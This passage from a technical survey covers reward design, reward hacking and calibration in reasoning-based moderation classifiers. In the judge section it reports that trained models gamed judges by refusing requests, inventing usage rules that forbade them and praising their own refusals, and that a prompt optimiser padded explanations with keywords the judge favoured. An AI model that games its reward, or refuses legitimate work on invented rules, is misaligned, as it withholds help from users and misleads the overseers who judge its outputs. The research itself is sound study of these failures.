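| 50 | $\sin(\pi/8)$ | 0.38 |
| 200 | $\sin(\pi/2)$ | 1 |
| 400 | $\sin(\pi)$ | 0 |
| 600 | $\sin(3\pi/2)$ | −1 |
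| 1,000 | $\sin(5\pi/2)$ | 1 |

The last two rows show a flaw in the formula. The reward rises again past three times the target, and a trace of 1,000 tokens earns as much as one of 200. Chen and colleagues used a target of 512 and mention no cap, so the second peak would be at 2,560 tokens. A model that starts near the target may never produce traces that long, but limiting the length or setting the reward to zero beyond twice the target would remove the risk.

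The diversity reward depends on $p$, the rate at which trigrams (sequences of three tokens or words) repeat within the trace. The formula in the paper simplifies to

$$r_{\text{div}} = 1 - \sin\left(\frac{\pi p}{2}\right).$$

If $p$ is the share of trigrams that have already occurred, a trace without repetition gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls quickly at first, to 0.69 when a fifth of the trigrams are repeats.

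Suppose a model pads a 50-token trace to 200 tokens by writing it out four times. Its length reward rises from 0.38 to 1, but about three quarters of its trigrams are now repeats, so its diversity reward falls from 1 to 0.08. The sum of the two rewards drops from 1.38 to 1.08. Filler in new words would still increase the sum, because the diversity reward measures repetition, not relevance.

Chen and colleagues report that their rewards improved on a standard GRPO pipeline. After this stage, the model's macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) was 77.4 on OpenAI's moderation dataset in English and 84.9 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. An earlier reasoning guard model of the same size, trained on 127,600 examples, scored 74.9 and 84.2. Chen and colleagues didn't test the length and diversity rewards separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

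### Repetition and language switching

*GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model that decides whether a text is safe and, if not, names the category of risk. When rewarded only for the outcome, the model sometimes repeated itself or switched language in the middle of a reasoning trace. A reward based only on the answer doesn't penalize either behavior.

Their remedy was a stricter format reward. An output gets a format score of 1 only if it has the right structure, stays in one language and passes a check for repeated word sequences. The score drops to 0.5 if the whole output is at least 2.5 times as long as the reasoning section, because the model had also begun to ramble after its reasoning ended. The total reward is a product:

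$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (\alpha_1 R_{\text{safety}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{category}}).$$

With equal weights, an output with the right safety label but the wrong category earns 0.5, or nothing if it switches language. An output with both answers wrong also earns nothing, however well formatted it is. This avoids the conflict in Meta's sum of rewards.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The second row shows the results of training with the simpler rewards of RSafe, the guard model from the Netflix example. A response counts as repetitive if it contains more than ten repeated five-word sequences.

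| Training | Average words | Mixed languages | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 375 | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Reinforcement learning, RSafe's rewards | 1,374 | 31.63% | 3.28% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSPR's rewards | 172 | 15.63% | 0.38% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with GSPR's rewards | 78 | 0.04% | 1.00% |

The new rewards nearly eliminated repetition but only halved language switching. On the other base model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching increased from 0.11% to 3.56%. A short round of SFT beforehand, on 1,383 reasoning traces from Gemini-2.5-Flash, solved the problem on both models. That fits the way GRPO works, because if a model rarely switches language to begin with, there is little for the reward to correct.

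GSPR doesn't reward short reasoning, yet responses shrank from 375 words after SFT to 78 after reinforcement learning, and from 291 to 34 on Qwen2.5-7B. Many declines that other researchers call a collapse are less steep. But on Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 86.4% on the safety label and from 69.8% to 77.9% on the category. Li, Zeng and colleagues present the shorter reasoning as a gain in efficiency.

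The extra rewards didn't always improve accuracy on the main label, though. Without the SFT stage, safety accuracy on Qwen3-8B was 84.1% with GSPR's rewards and 84.4% with RSafe's. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 82.3% and 85.5%. So more detailed rewards won't necessarily produce the gain that Meta saw.

### When a penalty for length destroys accuracy

Some developers have the opposite worry, that reasoning is too long and uses too much compute, so they reward brevity. *GuardReasoner-Omni* trains a model to judge both a user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. The model earns the bonus for conciseness only if both labels are correct, so the length of its reasoning doesn't affect its reward on cases it gets wrong.

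Lee, Lee and colleagues investigated what happens without that restriction in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a study from June 2026. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. Leaving out the format term, the reward in their main comparison was

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is the maximum of 8,192 tokens. The second term is a bonus for short correct answers. The third applies a length signal to wrong answers, with a strength of $\beta$. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 after 1,200 training steps.

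| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta = 0$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Four of the five trained models lost more than 20 points of accuracy as their reasoning shrank. Lee and colleagues conclude that a length signal on wrong answers is the main cause. Across their experiments, all eight runs with a continuous signal of this kind collapsed, compared with one of the six runs without one.

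Their explanation is less convincing than this count. They argue that the model learns to make its wrong answers shorter, but the formula they print favours longer ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens gets −0.015. Another of their rewards, which subtracts $0.3\,\ell/L$ from every answer, does favour short wrong answers. The model trained with it fell to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

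Lee and colleagues also claim, mistakenly, that the advantages grow without limit when all answers in a group are wrong and nearly equal in length. For two rollouts with different rewards, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference. For 16 rollouts, no advantage can exceed 3.87.

If all answers in a group are correct, only length distinguishes them, and a difference of ten tokens can produce as strong an update as a difference of a thousand. This also happens with $\beta = 0$, which may be why one of those runs collapsed. A classifier that labels most posts correctly produces many such groups, so it could be especially prone to this problem, although Lee and colleagues tested only mathematics.

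They propose three safeguards. Only correct answers earn the bonus for brevity, the length budget follows the current average length of correct answers, and the weight of the bonus falls when accuracy drops. A model trained this way kept 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens. They also found a warning sign in the runs that collapsed. About 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the groups had no variation in reward.

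For a classifier, a target length is probably safer than a bonus for brevity, because a bonus like the one above is largest when there is no reasoning at all. A moderation team might also notice too late that the reasoning has collapsed, because the classifier may keep labelling familiar posts correctly until the rules change. In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy falls visibly when the reasoning disappears.

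### The judge as a new target

Programs can score labels, formats and lengths, but scoring the quality of reasoning usually takes a judge model, which gives the classifier something new to exploit. During Meta's training, the accuracy reward soon levelled off while the rubric score kept rising for most of the run. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model learning more about the structure of the task. But it could equally have been learning what the judge scores highly, since the rubric score would rise in either case.

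In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. They then trained three chat models with GRPO to maximize each judge's scores, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. The task was to follow general instructions, not to classify.

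With judges that didn't reason, the chat models eventually earned close to the top score from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Giving the judge a rubric didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu, Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to a 14-billion-parameter judge. On a fixed test set, this judge scored 89.7 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 89.3. But the chat models trained with the rubric judge still learned to exploit it. So a judge can do well on a test set and still fail in training, because training produces outputs unlike any in the test set.

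Judges that reasoned seemed to solve the problem, but only if they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces and reasoned at length. The chat models these judges trained kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b too. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone were exploited much like those that didn't reason.

Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from one of the successful models and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused the request, invented a usage rule that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. Warning gpt-oss-120b about this strategy in its instructions didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of several much stronger models.

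Meta's classifier has less room for this trick because a program checks the label, so flattering the judge can't earn the accuracy reward. But the judge's score makes up a quarter of the total reward, and when all rollouts in a group have the same label, format score and length score, it determines the whole update. The trick relies on an invented rule, which is also one of the errors that Meta's rubric was supposed to prevent.

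Simpler tricks can also exploit a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote another model's prompt to improve its scores. One judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the model's explanations, so the program put a standard introduction full of those keywords before every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the explanations were no better. This was prompt optimisation, not reinforcement learning, but a moderation judge that looks for the names of rules would be open to the same trick.

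A better judge would solve only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. Even when strong models applied the rubric, a trained model could beat its untrained version on the listed criteria but lose to it when the same kind of judge compared whole answers. The trained model had met the criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric didn't mention, such as precision, relevance and conciseness. A moderation rubric might fail to ask for evidence in the user's favour, so a trace could apply every rule correctly without mentioning that the post was a joke between friends.

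*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes making the rubric less predictable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, while always keeping at least three. All rollouts in a group are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Teams can also test a judge before relying on it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge a known bias and studies how the model learns to exploit it during training. A moderation team could do the same with a bias towards rule names and check whether its monitoring detects the exploitation.

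Judges may also have biases that matter particularly in moderation. Explaining why a post is hateful often requires spelling out the stereotype behind it. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) had language models write three explanations for each of 30,899 posts. The first was based on the post alone, the second also used whether people had found it offensive, and the third added their notes about the target group and the stereotype. Judges with a rubric scored the third explanation higher than the second in only 11% of cases, and two widely used reward models did so in 23% and 28%. Explanations with sanitised wording scored 37% higher on average.

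Human readers didn't share this preference. For offensive posts, they preferred the third explanation to the second, but only 59% of the time. Vecchi and colleagues didn't use these scores to train a classifier. A classifier trained with them might learn to write that a post "contains harmful content about a group" and leave out what the post claims about the group, which a reviewer needs to know.

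### Persuading a judge and producing a label

Even a judge that has none of these weaknesses and rewards only accurate, complete and relevant traces can't determine whether a trace affected the label.

Suppose the classifier labels the account that sells counterfeit watches a violation because its biography contains the word "replica". With a label-only reward, it might have justified the label by citing a link that doesn't exist. With a rubric reward, it learns to describe the watches and cite the rule against counterfeits. This explanation deserves full marks from the judge and is useful to a reviewer, but the label still depends on the word "replica". If a museum shop advertises replicas of Roman coins, the classifier may label it a violation for the same reason, and will then justify the wrong label as convincingly as it can.

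A judge reads only the text, so detecting this requires an experiment on the classifier. The truncation test that Yu and colleagues used would show whether the label was settled before the reasoning began. One can also change a finding in the middle of the trace, say from "the watches are counterfeit" to "the watches are genuine", and let the model continue. If it still answers "violation", the finding didn't determine its answer.

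Meta's results offer indirect evidence that the reasoning affected the labels. The rubric term rewards only the reasoning trace, yet the labels also improved. If the trace had no effect on the label, one might expect the rubric term to improve only the traces.

Another explanation is that the rubric reward helps the model judge a post correctly before it writes anything. The reward lets GRPO learn from groups in which all labels are the same, and it teaches the model to recognise the conditions of each rule, and both could have this effect. Similarly, Sreedhar and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning traces improved a guard model even when it answered without reasoning.

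The 2026 studies of judges and rubrics discussed here don't settle the question, because none trains a classifier with a rubric reward. They deal with open-ended answers, search, prompt optimisation or the scoring of explanations. Meta could answer the question by giving its existing models an empty trace and checking whether the rubric-trained classifier keeps its advantage.

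## Why scores cluster near 0 and 1 after reasoning

A classifier's score is the probability of a single token that comes after its reasoning trace. The trace has usually determined which token that will be, so the score is usually close to 0 or 1 and is little help in setting a threshold. This can happen even when the trace is long and accurate, because rewards for format, length and quality act on the trace rather than on the score.

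### Two probabilities for one label

Liu and colleagues at Meta explain the problem by separating two quantities. Let $q$ be the input (instructions, rules and post), $r$ a reasoning trace and $y$ the label. The usual score is $P(y \mid r, q)$, the probability of the label after one particular trace. A moderation team would rather have $P(y \mid q)$, the probability of the label given the input alone. The law of total probability connects them:

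$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(y \mid r, q).$$

The sum runs over all the traces the model could write, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it.

Suppose that 70% of the possible traces for a borderline post end in "violation" and 30% end in "no violation". After a trace that ends in "violation", the violation label has a probability of 0.99, and after one that ends the other way it has 0.01. Then

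$$P(\text{violation} \mid q) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70.$$

But the classifier normally writes only one trace, so the post gets a score of 0.99 or 0.01 and never anything near 0.70. A blatant violation, for which every trace ends in "violation", also gets 0.99. The model's uncertainty about the borderline post affects which trace it writes, and a score taken from one trace doesn't show it. (Averaging the scores from several traces can recover some of it.)

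Neither quantity is the probability that the label is correct. If every trace for a post contains the same misreading of the rules, $P(y \mid q)$ is close to 1 even though the label is wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether this particular answer is correct given the reasoning behind it. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction and defines the target for confidence after reasoning as the probability that the answer is correct, given the question, the trace and the answer itself. A score that met this target would be lower after a trace that omits one of the rule's conditions than after a trace that covers them all. The probability of the decision token instead depends mostly on the conclusion already written in the trace.

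### The decision token as a copy of the conclusion

In Meta's example output, the trace goes through numbered steps and ends with a final decision. The model then fills in the record that contains the label. To predict the label, it only has to repeat the decision it has just written, so it no longer has to judge the post.

Yaldiz and colleagues call this an extraction step and tested it in two experiments. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, before any training on the tasks. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and OpenAI's moderation dataset.

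For the rollout test, they sampled 64 outputs per question and recorded the probability of the decision token in each. For the swap test, they took a question that the model had answered with confidence close to 1 and replaced its trace with one that the model had written for a different question and that led to a different label. Then they let the model answer again.

| Result | Dataset | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
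|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tokens with a probability above 0.99 | CommonsenseQA | 97.62% | 98.93% | 99.85% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 99.80% | 94.62% | 97.16% |
| Labels that flipped after the swap | CommonsenseQA | 92.15% | 96.88% | 99.42% |
| | OpenAI moderation | 100.00% | 92.36% | 96.85% |

Nearly all the sampled outputs had extreme confidence, whether the label was right or wrong. When the reasoning trace was replaced with one about a different input, nearly all the labels matched the new trace's conclusion, with probabilities very close to 1. For example, if the model had called a bread recipe safe and then received a trace that discussed a threatening message and ended in "unsafe", it would typically call the recipe unsafe.

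Extreme probabilities and flips also vary together across models. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter model had the most of both, and the smallest model had the fewest. On the moderation data, the smallest model had the most of both, and the 4-billion-parameter model had the fewest. Six pairs of numbers are weak evidence, but one would expect this pattern if copying the conclusion causes the extreme confidence.

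The swap is an extreme test, since in normal use the trace is at least about the right post. It shows that the decision token follows the trace, but not that the reasoning determined the label. A model may lean towards a label before it starts reasoning, then write a trace that supports that label and copy the conclusion. Truncation tests by Yu and colleagues found answers that were settled in this way before the reasoning began.

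The swap also replaces the whole trace, so it can't separate the effect of the stated conclusion from that of the arguments for it. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, came closer to separating them. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answer questions about images and kept the 3,900 cases in which the trace contained the final answer. They then blanked out every occurrence of that answer in the trace and recalculated the answer's probability. The answers stayed the same, so accuracy couldn't change.

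They measured how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one:

| Condition | Ranking quality |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning, answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning, random words blanked out | 0.210 |

Blanking out the answer in the reasoning trace reversed about 94% of the damage from reasoning, so most of that damage came from the answer being in the trace. This would be harder to test for a moderation classifier, because a trace can contain the conclusion without the label, for instance in a statement that a post "breaks the rule on counterfeits".

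Welch and colleagues also found that longer traces went with lower confidence, so the amount of text doesn't inflate the score. If the same is true of moderation, a classifier whose reasoning has shrunk to one sentence can produce scores as extreme as one that writes 250 words, provided the sentence reveals the label. Rewarding better reasoning may not make scores less extreme, since a well-argued trace usually has a clear conclusion.

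Even within the last few hundredths of the scale, the probability can carry some information about the quality of the reasoning. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a coherent but mistaken argument led a model to the wrong option with a probability of 94%, while sound arguments typically gave more than 99%.

### How Apple compared classifiers with and without reasoning

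*Reasoning's Razor*, by Chegini and colleagues at Apple, is the most detailed study of how this affects classifiers. It covers two tasks. The first is safety detection, which means deciding whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe, and it has nine test sets, four of prompts and five of responses. The second is hallucination detection, which means deciding whether an answer is faithful to a reference document, and it has six test sets.

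They compared three groups of models:

- **general models**, which they prompted to reason: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion;
- **reasoning models**, which reason by default: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1;
- **fine-tuned classifiers**: Llama-3-8B for safety, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B for hallucinations.

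Each model labelled the test items once with reasoning and once without. For the run without reasoning, Chegini and colleagues started the reasoning models' output with an empty reasoning section.

With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier gave most examples scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it labeled incorrectly. Without reasoning, it gave many more scores between 0.3 and 0.7 and was less confident when it was wrong.

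Chegini and colleagues investigated the source of the extreme scores by cutting off the reasoning trace after each token and measuring the probability of "unsafe" at that point. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. They then averaged these probability curves over all the false positives, the harmless or faithful items that a model had wrongly flagged. In both tasks, the average probability rose steadily towards 100%.

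The averages include only items that the model ended up flagging, so each curve had to finish above 0.5, and the rise alone doesn't show that reasoning pushes models towards false alarms. But the models became almost certain about these items, whereas a model that had doubts might have stopped at 0.6 or 0.7.

Reasoning reduced the number of safe items that Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe at the default threshold from 1,095 to 453. It corrected 705 of the original errors and added 63 new ones. The model had written an argument for flagging each of the remaining 453 items, and these false alarms are hard to remove by raising the threshold.

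The next table gives the averages over the nine safety sets, weighted by their size. "Recall" here means TPR at 1% FPR.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall, no reasoning | Recall, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
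| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

All six had lower recall at the strict threshold when they reasoned. The fine-tuned classifier lost almost two thirds of its recall and did worse with reasoning on all nine test sets. On two of them, HarmBench and XSTest, its recall fell to zero, so any threshold low enough to catch a single unsafe response also flagged more than 1% of the safe ones. The gap was smaller at looser limits. When up to 5% of safe items could be flagged, the classifier caught 46.0% of unsafe items with reasoning and 62.6% without.

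The gain in accuracy is much less consistent. On the safety sets, accuracy rose by more than two points for only one model in the table and fell for two, although Chegini and colleagues summarise their results as a trade-off in which reasoning improves accuracy but lowers recall at strict thresholds.

Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from where the threshold is set. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, reasoning raised the fine-tuned classifier's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4%. However, the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was slightly better without reasoning (0.950 compared with 0.921). The classifier that didn't reason therefore ranked the items well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold. Choosing the threshold on validation data, as Meta does, could probably have recovered much of the difference in accuracy without reasoning.

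### Near-ties at the top

A classifier can become more accurate and still fail under a strict limit. In a constructed example, a classifier scores 100 violations and 1,000 harmless posts, with and without reasoning.

| Score | Violations, no reasoning | Harmless, no reasoning | Violations, reasoning | Harmless, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 to 0.99 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
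| 0.5 to 0.7 | 15 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | 25 | 920 | 20 | 960 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 80 violations with reasoning, compared with 75 without it, and flags 40 harmless posts instead of 80, so accuracy rises from 90.5% to 94.5%.

Suppose the team can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless posts, which is ten posts. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.7 flags ten harmless posts and still catches 60 violations. With reasoning, raising the threshold to 0.7 or even 0.9 removes none of the 120 flagged posts, because they all score above 0.99. The team has to separate them by near-ties such as 0.9994 and 0.9991. If the order of these scores is unrelated to which posts are violations, a threshold that flags ten of the 40 harmless posts also flags about a quarter of the 80 violations, or about 20.

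If the scores are rounded to two decimals, all 120 posts score 1.00. No threshold can then separate them, so the classifier flags either all of them or none, and its recall under the limit is zero.

A threshold that has to separate nearly tied scores is also sensitive to small changes. If the best threshold on a team's validation sample is 0.9993, a tiny shift in the scores after a model update or prompt change can make the classifier raise many more false alarms or miss most of the violations. Without reasoning, a small shift around a threshold of 0.7 would change the decision on only a few posts.

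### Why CovidQA is an exception

Reasoning doesn't always reduce recall at a strict threshold. On CovidQA, which involves checking answers to COVID-19 questions against a text, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinated answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at a 1% false positive rate.

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the low number of false alarms. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so reaching 1% meant removing 14 false alarms per 1,000 faithful answers. On the safety sets, the same model wrongly flagged 17.3% of safe items, so reaching 1% meant removing 163 per 1,000.

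In the constructed example, suppose reasoning left 12 harmless posts above 0.99 instead of 40. If the posts were in random order, the threshold could flag ten of those 12 and about 67 of the 80 violations. That is more than the 60 violations caught without reasoning, even though the scores are just as extreme.

A classifier that raises few false alarms with reasoning may still do as well or better without it. With reasoning, Lynx-8B wrongly flagged 4.2% of CovidQA's faithful answers, but its recall at 1% FPR was 57.4%, compared with 68.8% without reasoning. Lynx-70B's recall was also higher without reasoning, at 93.8% compared with 85.0%. Both models were trained to detect hallucinations and were already more than 91% accurate on CovidQA without reasoning. QwQ-32B had more to gain because it was only 85.1% accurate without reasoning, and its accuracy rose to 94.8% with it.

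Results on FinanceBench, which contains questions about financial documents, support the same conclusion. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 60.2% without reasoning and 89.5% with it. Its recall at 1% FPR also rose, from 10.2% to 15.8%, although it wrongly flagged 12.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold. Reasoning can therefore be worth using despite its effect on confidence when a model can hardly do the task without it. A moderation rule with several conditions might be such a task, but none of Apple's safety sets tests such rules.

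### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example as a number from 0 to 100, and reasoning seems to make this stated confidence better calibrated. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to behaviors such as exploring alternatives and backtracking, which let the model adjust its confidence as it reasons.

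This is consistent with the results on decision tokens. After a trace that lists arguments on both sides and decides narrowly for "violation", a model can copy the label with a probability of 0.99 and still write that it is 65% sure, because the stated number can reflect the doubts in the trace while the label only has to match the conclusion. However, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was generally too high, and even more so when they reasoned longer, especially on tasks where the extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy.

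In Apple's study, Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a stated confidence, and used the label's decision token and the stated confidence as separate scores on the safety sets. With reasoning, average recall at 1% FPR rose from 10.0% to 15.5% for stated confidence and fell from 30.6% to 16.8% for the decision token. Stated confidence does badly at strict thresholds because it takes only a few distinct values, so examples tie exactly. Even with reasoning, its recall was zero on four of the nine sets.

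Recall also depends on the prompt. With the prompt from Apple's main experiment, which didn't ask for a confidence score, the decision token's recall after reasoning was 8.1% instead of 16.8%. Asking for a score may have made the model reason more cautiously, but Chegini and colleagues don't test this.

### Extreme scores before reinforcement learning

The extreme scores appear in models with no reinforcement learning on the task. In the rollout test, the Qwen3 models hadn't yet seen any training examples, and at least 94.6% of their decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. Apple's fine-tuned safety classifier learned from reasoning traces by SFT alone.

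If a classifier gives every label a confidence of 1, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate. The three untrained Qwen3 models came close to this on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with error rates of 17.8%, 25.9% and 18.2% and ECEs of 16.2, 24.3 and 17.3 points. Their confidence was hardly more informative than a constant. The pattern remained after GRPO training on this task, and the smallest model finished with an error rate of 12.2% and an ECE of 12.2 points.

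Yaldiz and colleagues don't report how confident the untrained models were without reasoning, so their results alone can't rule out that these models are overconfident about everything. Fu and colleagues provide that comparison. They gave seven models, including Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o, more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and had them answer directly or reason first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for all seven, and it raised it more when the option was wrong. (Right answers usually had higher probabilities to begin with, so they had less room to rise.)

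Reasoning also changed some answers, which could itself affect calibration. Fu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is necessarily the same in both cases, but the ECE still rose for all seven models, from 6 to 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o. Over all questions, the ECE of the two OpenAI models fell because reasoning made their answers more accurate.

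Welch and colleagues ran a similar check on a pure classification task, identifying breeds of cats and dogs in photographs. With reasoning, their Qwen model's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.2%, and the ranking quality of its answer probabilities fell much further, from 0.710 to 0.231. So extreme scores can appear even where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

These experiments make it likely that much of the bimodality in RL-trained classifiers comes from writing a conclusion before the label. Training may also contribute. "Untrained" here means without training on the task, and all these models had been through their developers' general training, which for QwQ-32B included reinforcement learning. In Apple's experiments, SFT on reasoning traces lowered Llama-3-8B's recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8% and raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%. Perhaps the model learned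 that the label always matches the conclusion, because it was trained on thousands of traces with firm conclusions.

How much reinforcement learning added to the clustering at Meta is unknown. Liu and colleagues, like Yaldiz and colleagues, attribute the bimodal scores to the conclusion in the trace. But they compare scores from single traces with averaged scores and don't compare scores from before and after training. Scoring the same posts with the starting model, once with its own traces and once with empty ones, would show how much of the clustering existed before that training.

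## How training objectives create or reduce overconfidence

A classifier that copies its label from a finished reasoning trace gives that label an extreme probability even before reinforcement learning. The training objective can increase or reduce this overconfidence, depending on whether it acts on the probability of the decision token, the confidence the model states in words, or the rollout share (the share of the model's rollouts for a post that end in "violation").

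### Why a label-only reward favours certainty

Suppose that experts label 60% of posts of a certain kind as violations and the model can't tell these posts apart. Let $p$ be the chance that the reference label is "violation", here 0.6, and let $m$ be the rollout share. The expected label-only reward is

$$mp + (1-m)(1-p) = (1-p) + m(2p-1).$$

This reward is linear in $m$, so it is highest at $m = 0$ or $m = 1$. With $p = 0.6$, the reward is $0.4 + 0.2m$. A model that says "violation" in 60% of its rollouts, matching the experts, earns 0.52 on average, while one that always says it earns 0.60. With $p = 0.4$, the model does best by never saying it. The reward therefore pushes the model's rollouts toward full agreement with each other on a borderline post just as it does on a blatant one, so averaging over several traces recovers less uncertainty.

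The same formula applies to the decision token if $m$ is its probability after a given trace. Yaldiz and colleagues give the example of a token with a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, which training would still raise each time the trace earned a positive reward. In their own models, the token's probability had little room to rise because it was nearly always close to 1 already.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, extend the argument to complete outputs. Because the expected reward is linear in the output probabilities, they conclude that an optimal model always writes the same correct output. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over many correct outputs gets the same expected reward. Under a label-only reward, a classifier can keep writing varied traces as long as they all end in the same label.

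### Rewards that are highest at the true probability

A scoring rule rates a stated or predicted probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Two common proper rules are the log score, which is $\ln m$ if the post is a violation and $\ln(1-m)$ if it isn't, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between $m$ and the outcome (1 or 0). The table shows expected scores for $p = 0.6$, with a minus sign in front of the Brier score so that higher is better in every column.

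| Probability given to "violation" | Label-only reward | Log score | Negative Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | **−0.67** | **−0.24** |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.98 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | −1.85 | −0.39 |
| 1.00 | **0.60** | −∞ | −0.40 |

The slope of the expected log score is $p/m - (1-p)/(1-m)$, and the slope of the expected negative Brier score is $2(p-m)$. Both slopes are zero only at $m = p$. Both expected scores fall as $m$ moves away from $p$ in either direction, because a confident mistake lowers the score more than a little extra confidence raises it.

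The cross-entropy loss of SFT is the log score with its sign reversed. Yaldiz and colleagues cite this as the reason SFT on labels tends to produce calibrated classifiers. It doesn't guarantee calibration, because each training post has only one label. A model that memorises the posts can lower its loss by giving each label a probability near 1, and it may then be overconfident on new posts.

### How GRPO can undo a proper scoring rule

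Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that GRPO makes a model extremely overconfident when the model states a probability and is rewarded with the log score, although this reward might be expected to make it calibrated. They traced the overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The synthetic test has 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category has its own true rate of "yes" answers, and each question's answer is a random draw at that rate. A table of adjustable parameters stands in for the language model and picks one of 99 tokens, which represent probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. In a second test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the results of real laboratory experiments. It gave the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell.

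The table compares GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO, which scores each rollout against the average of the others in its group. An ECE of 0.239 equals 23.9 percentage points.

| Training method | ECE, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
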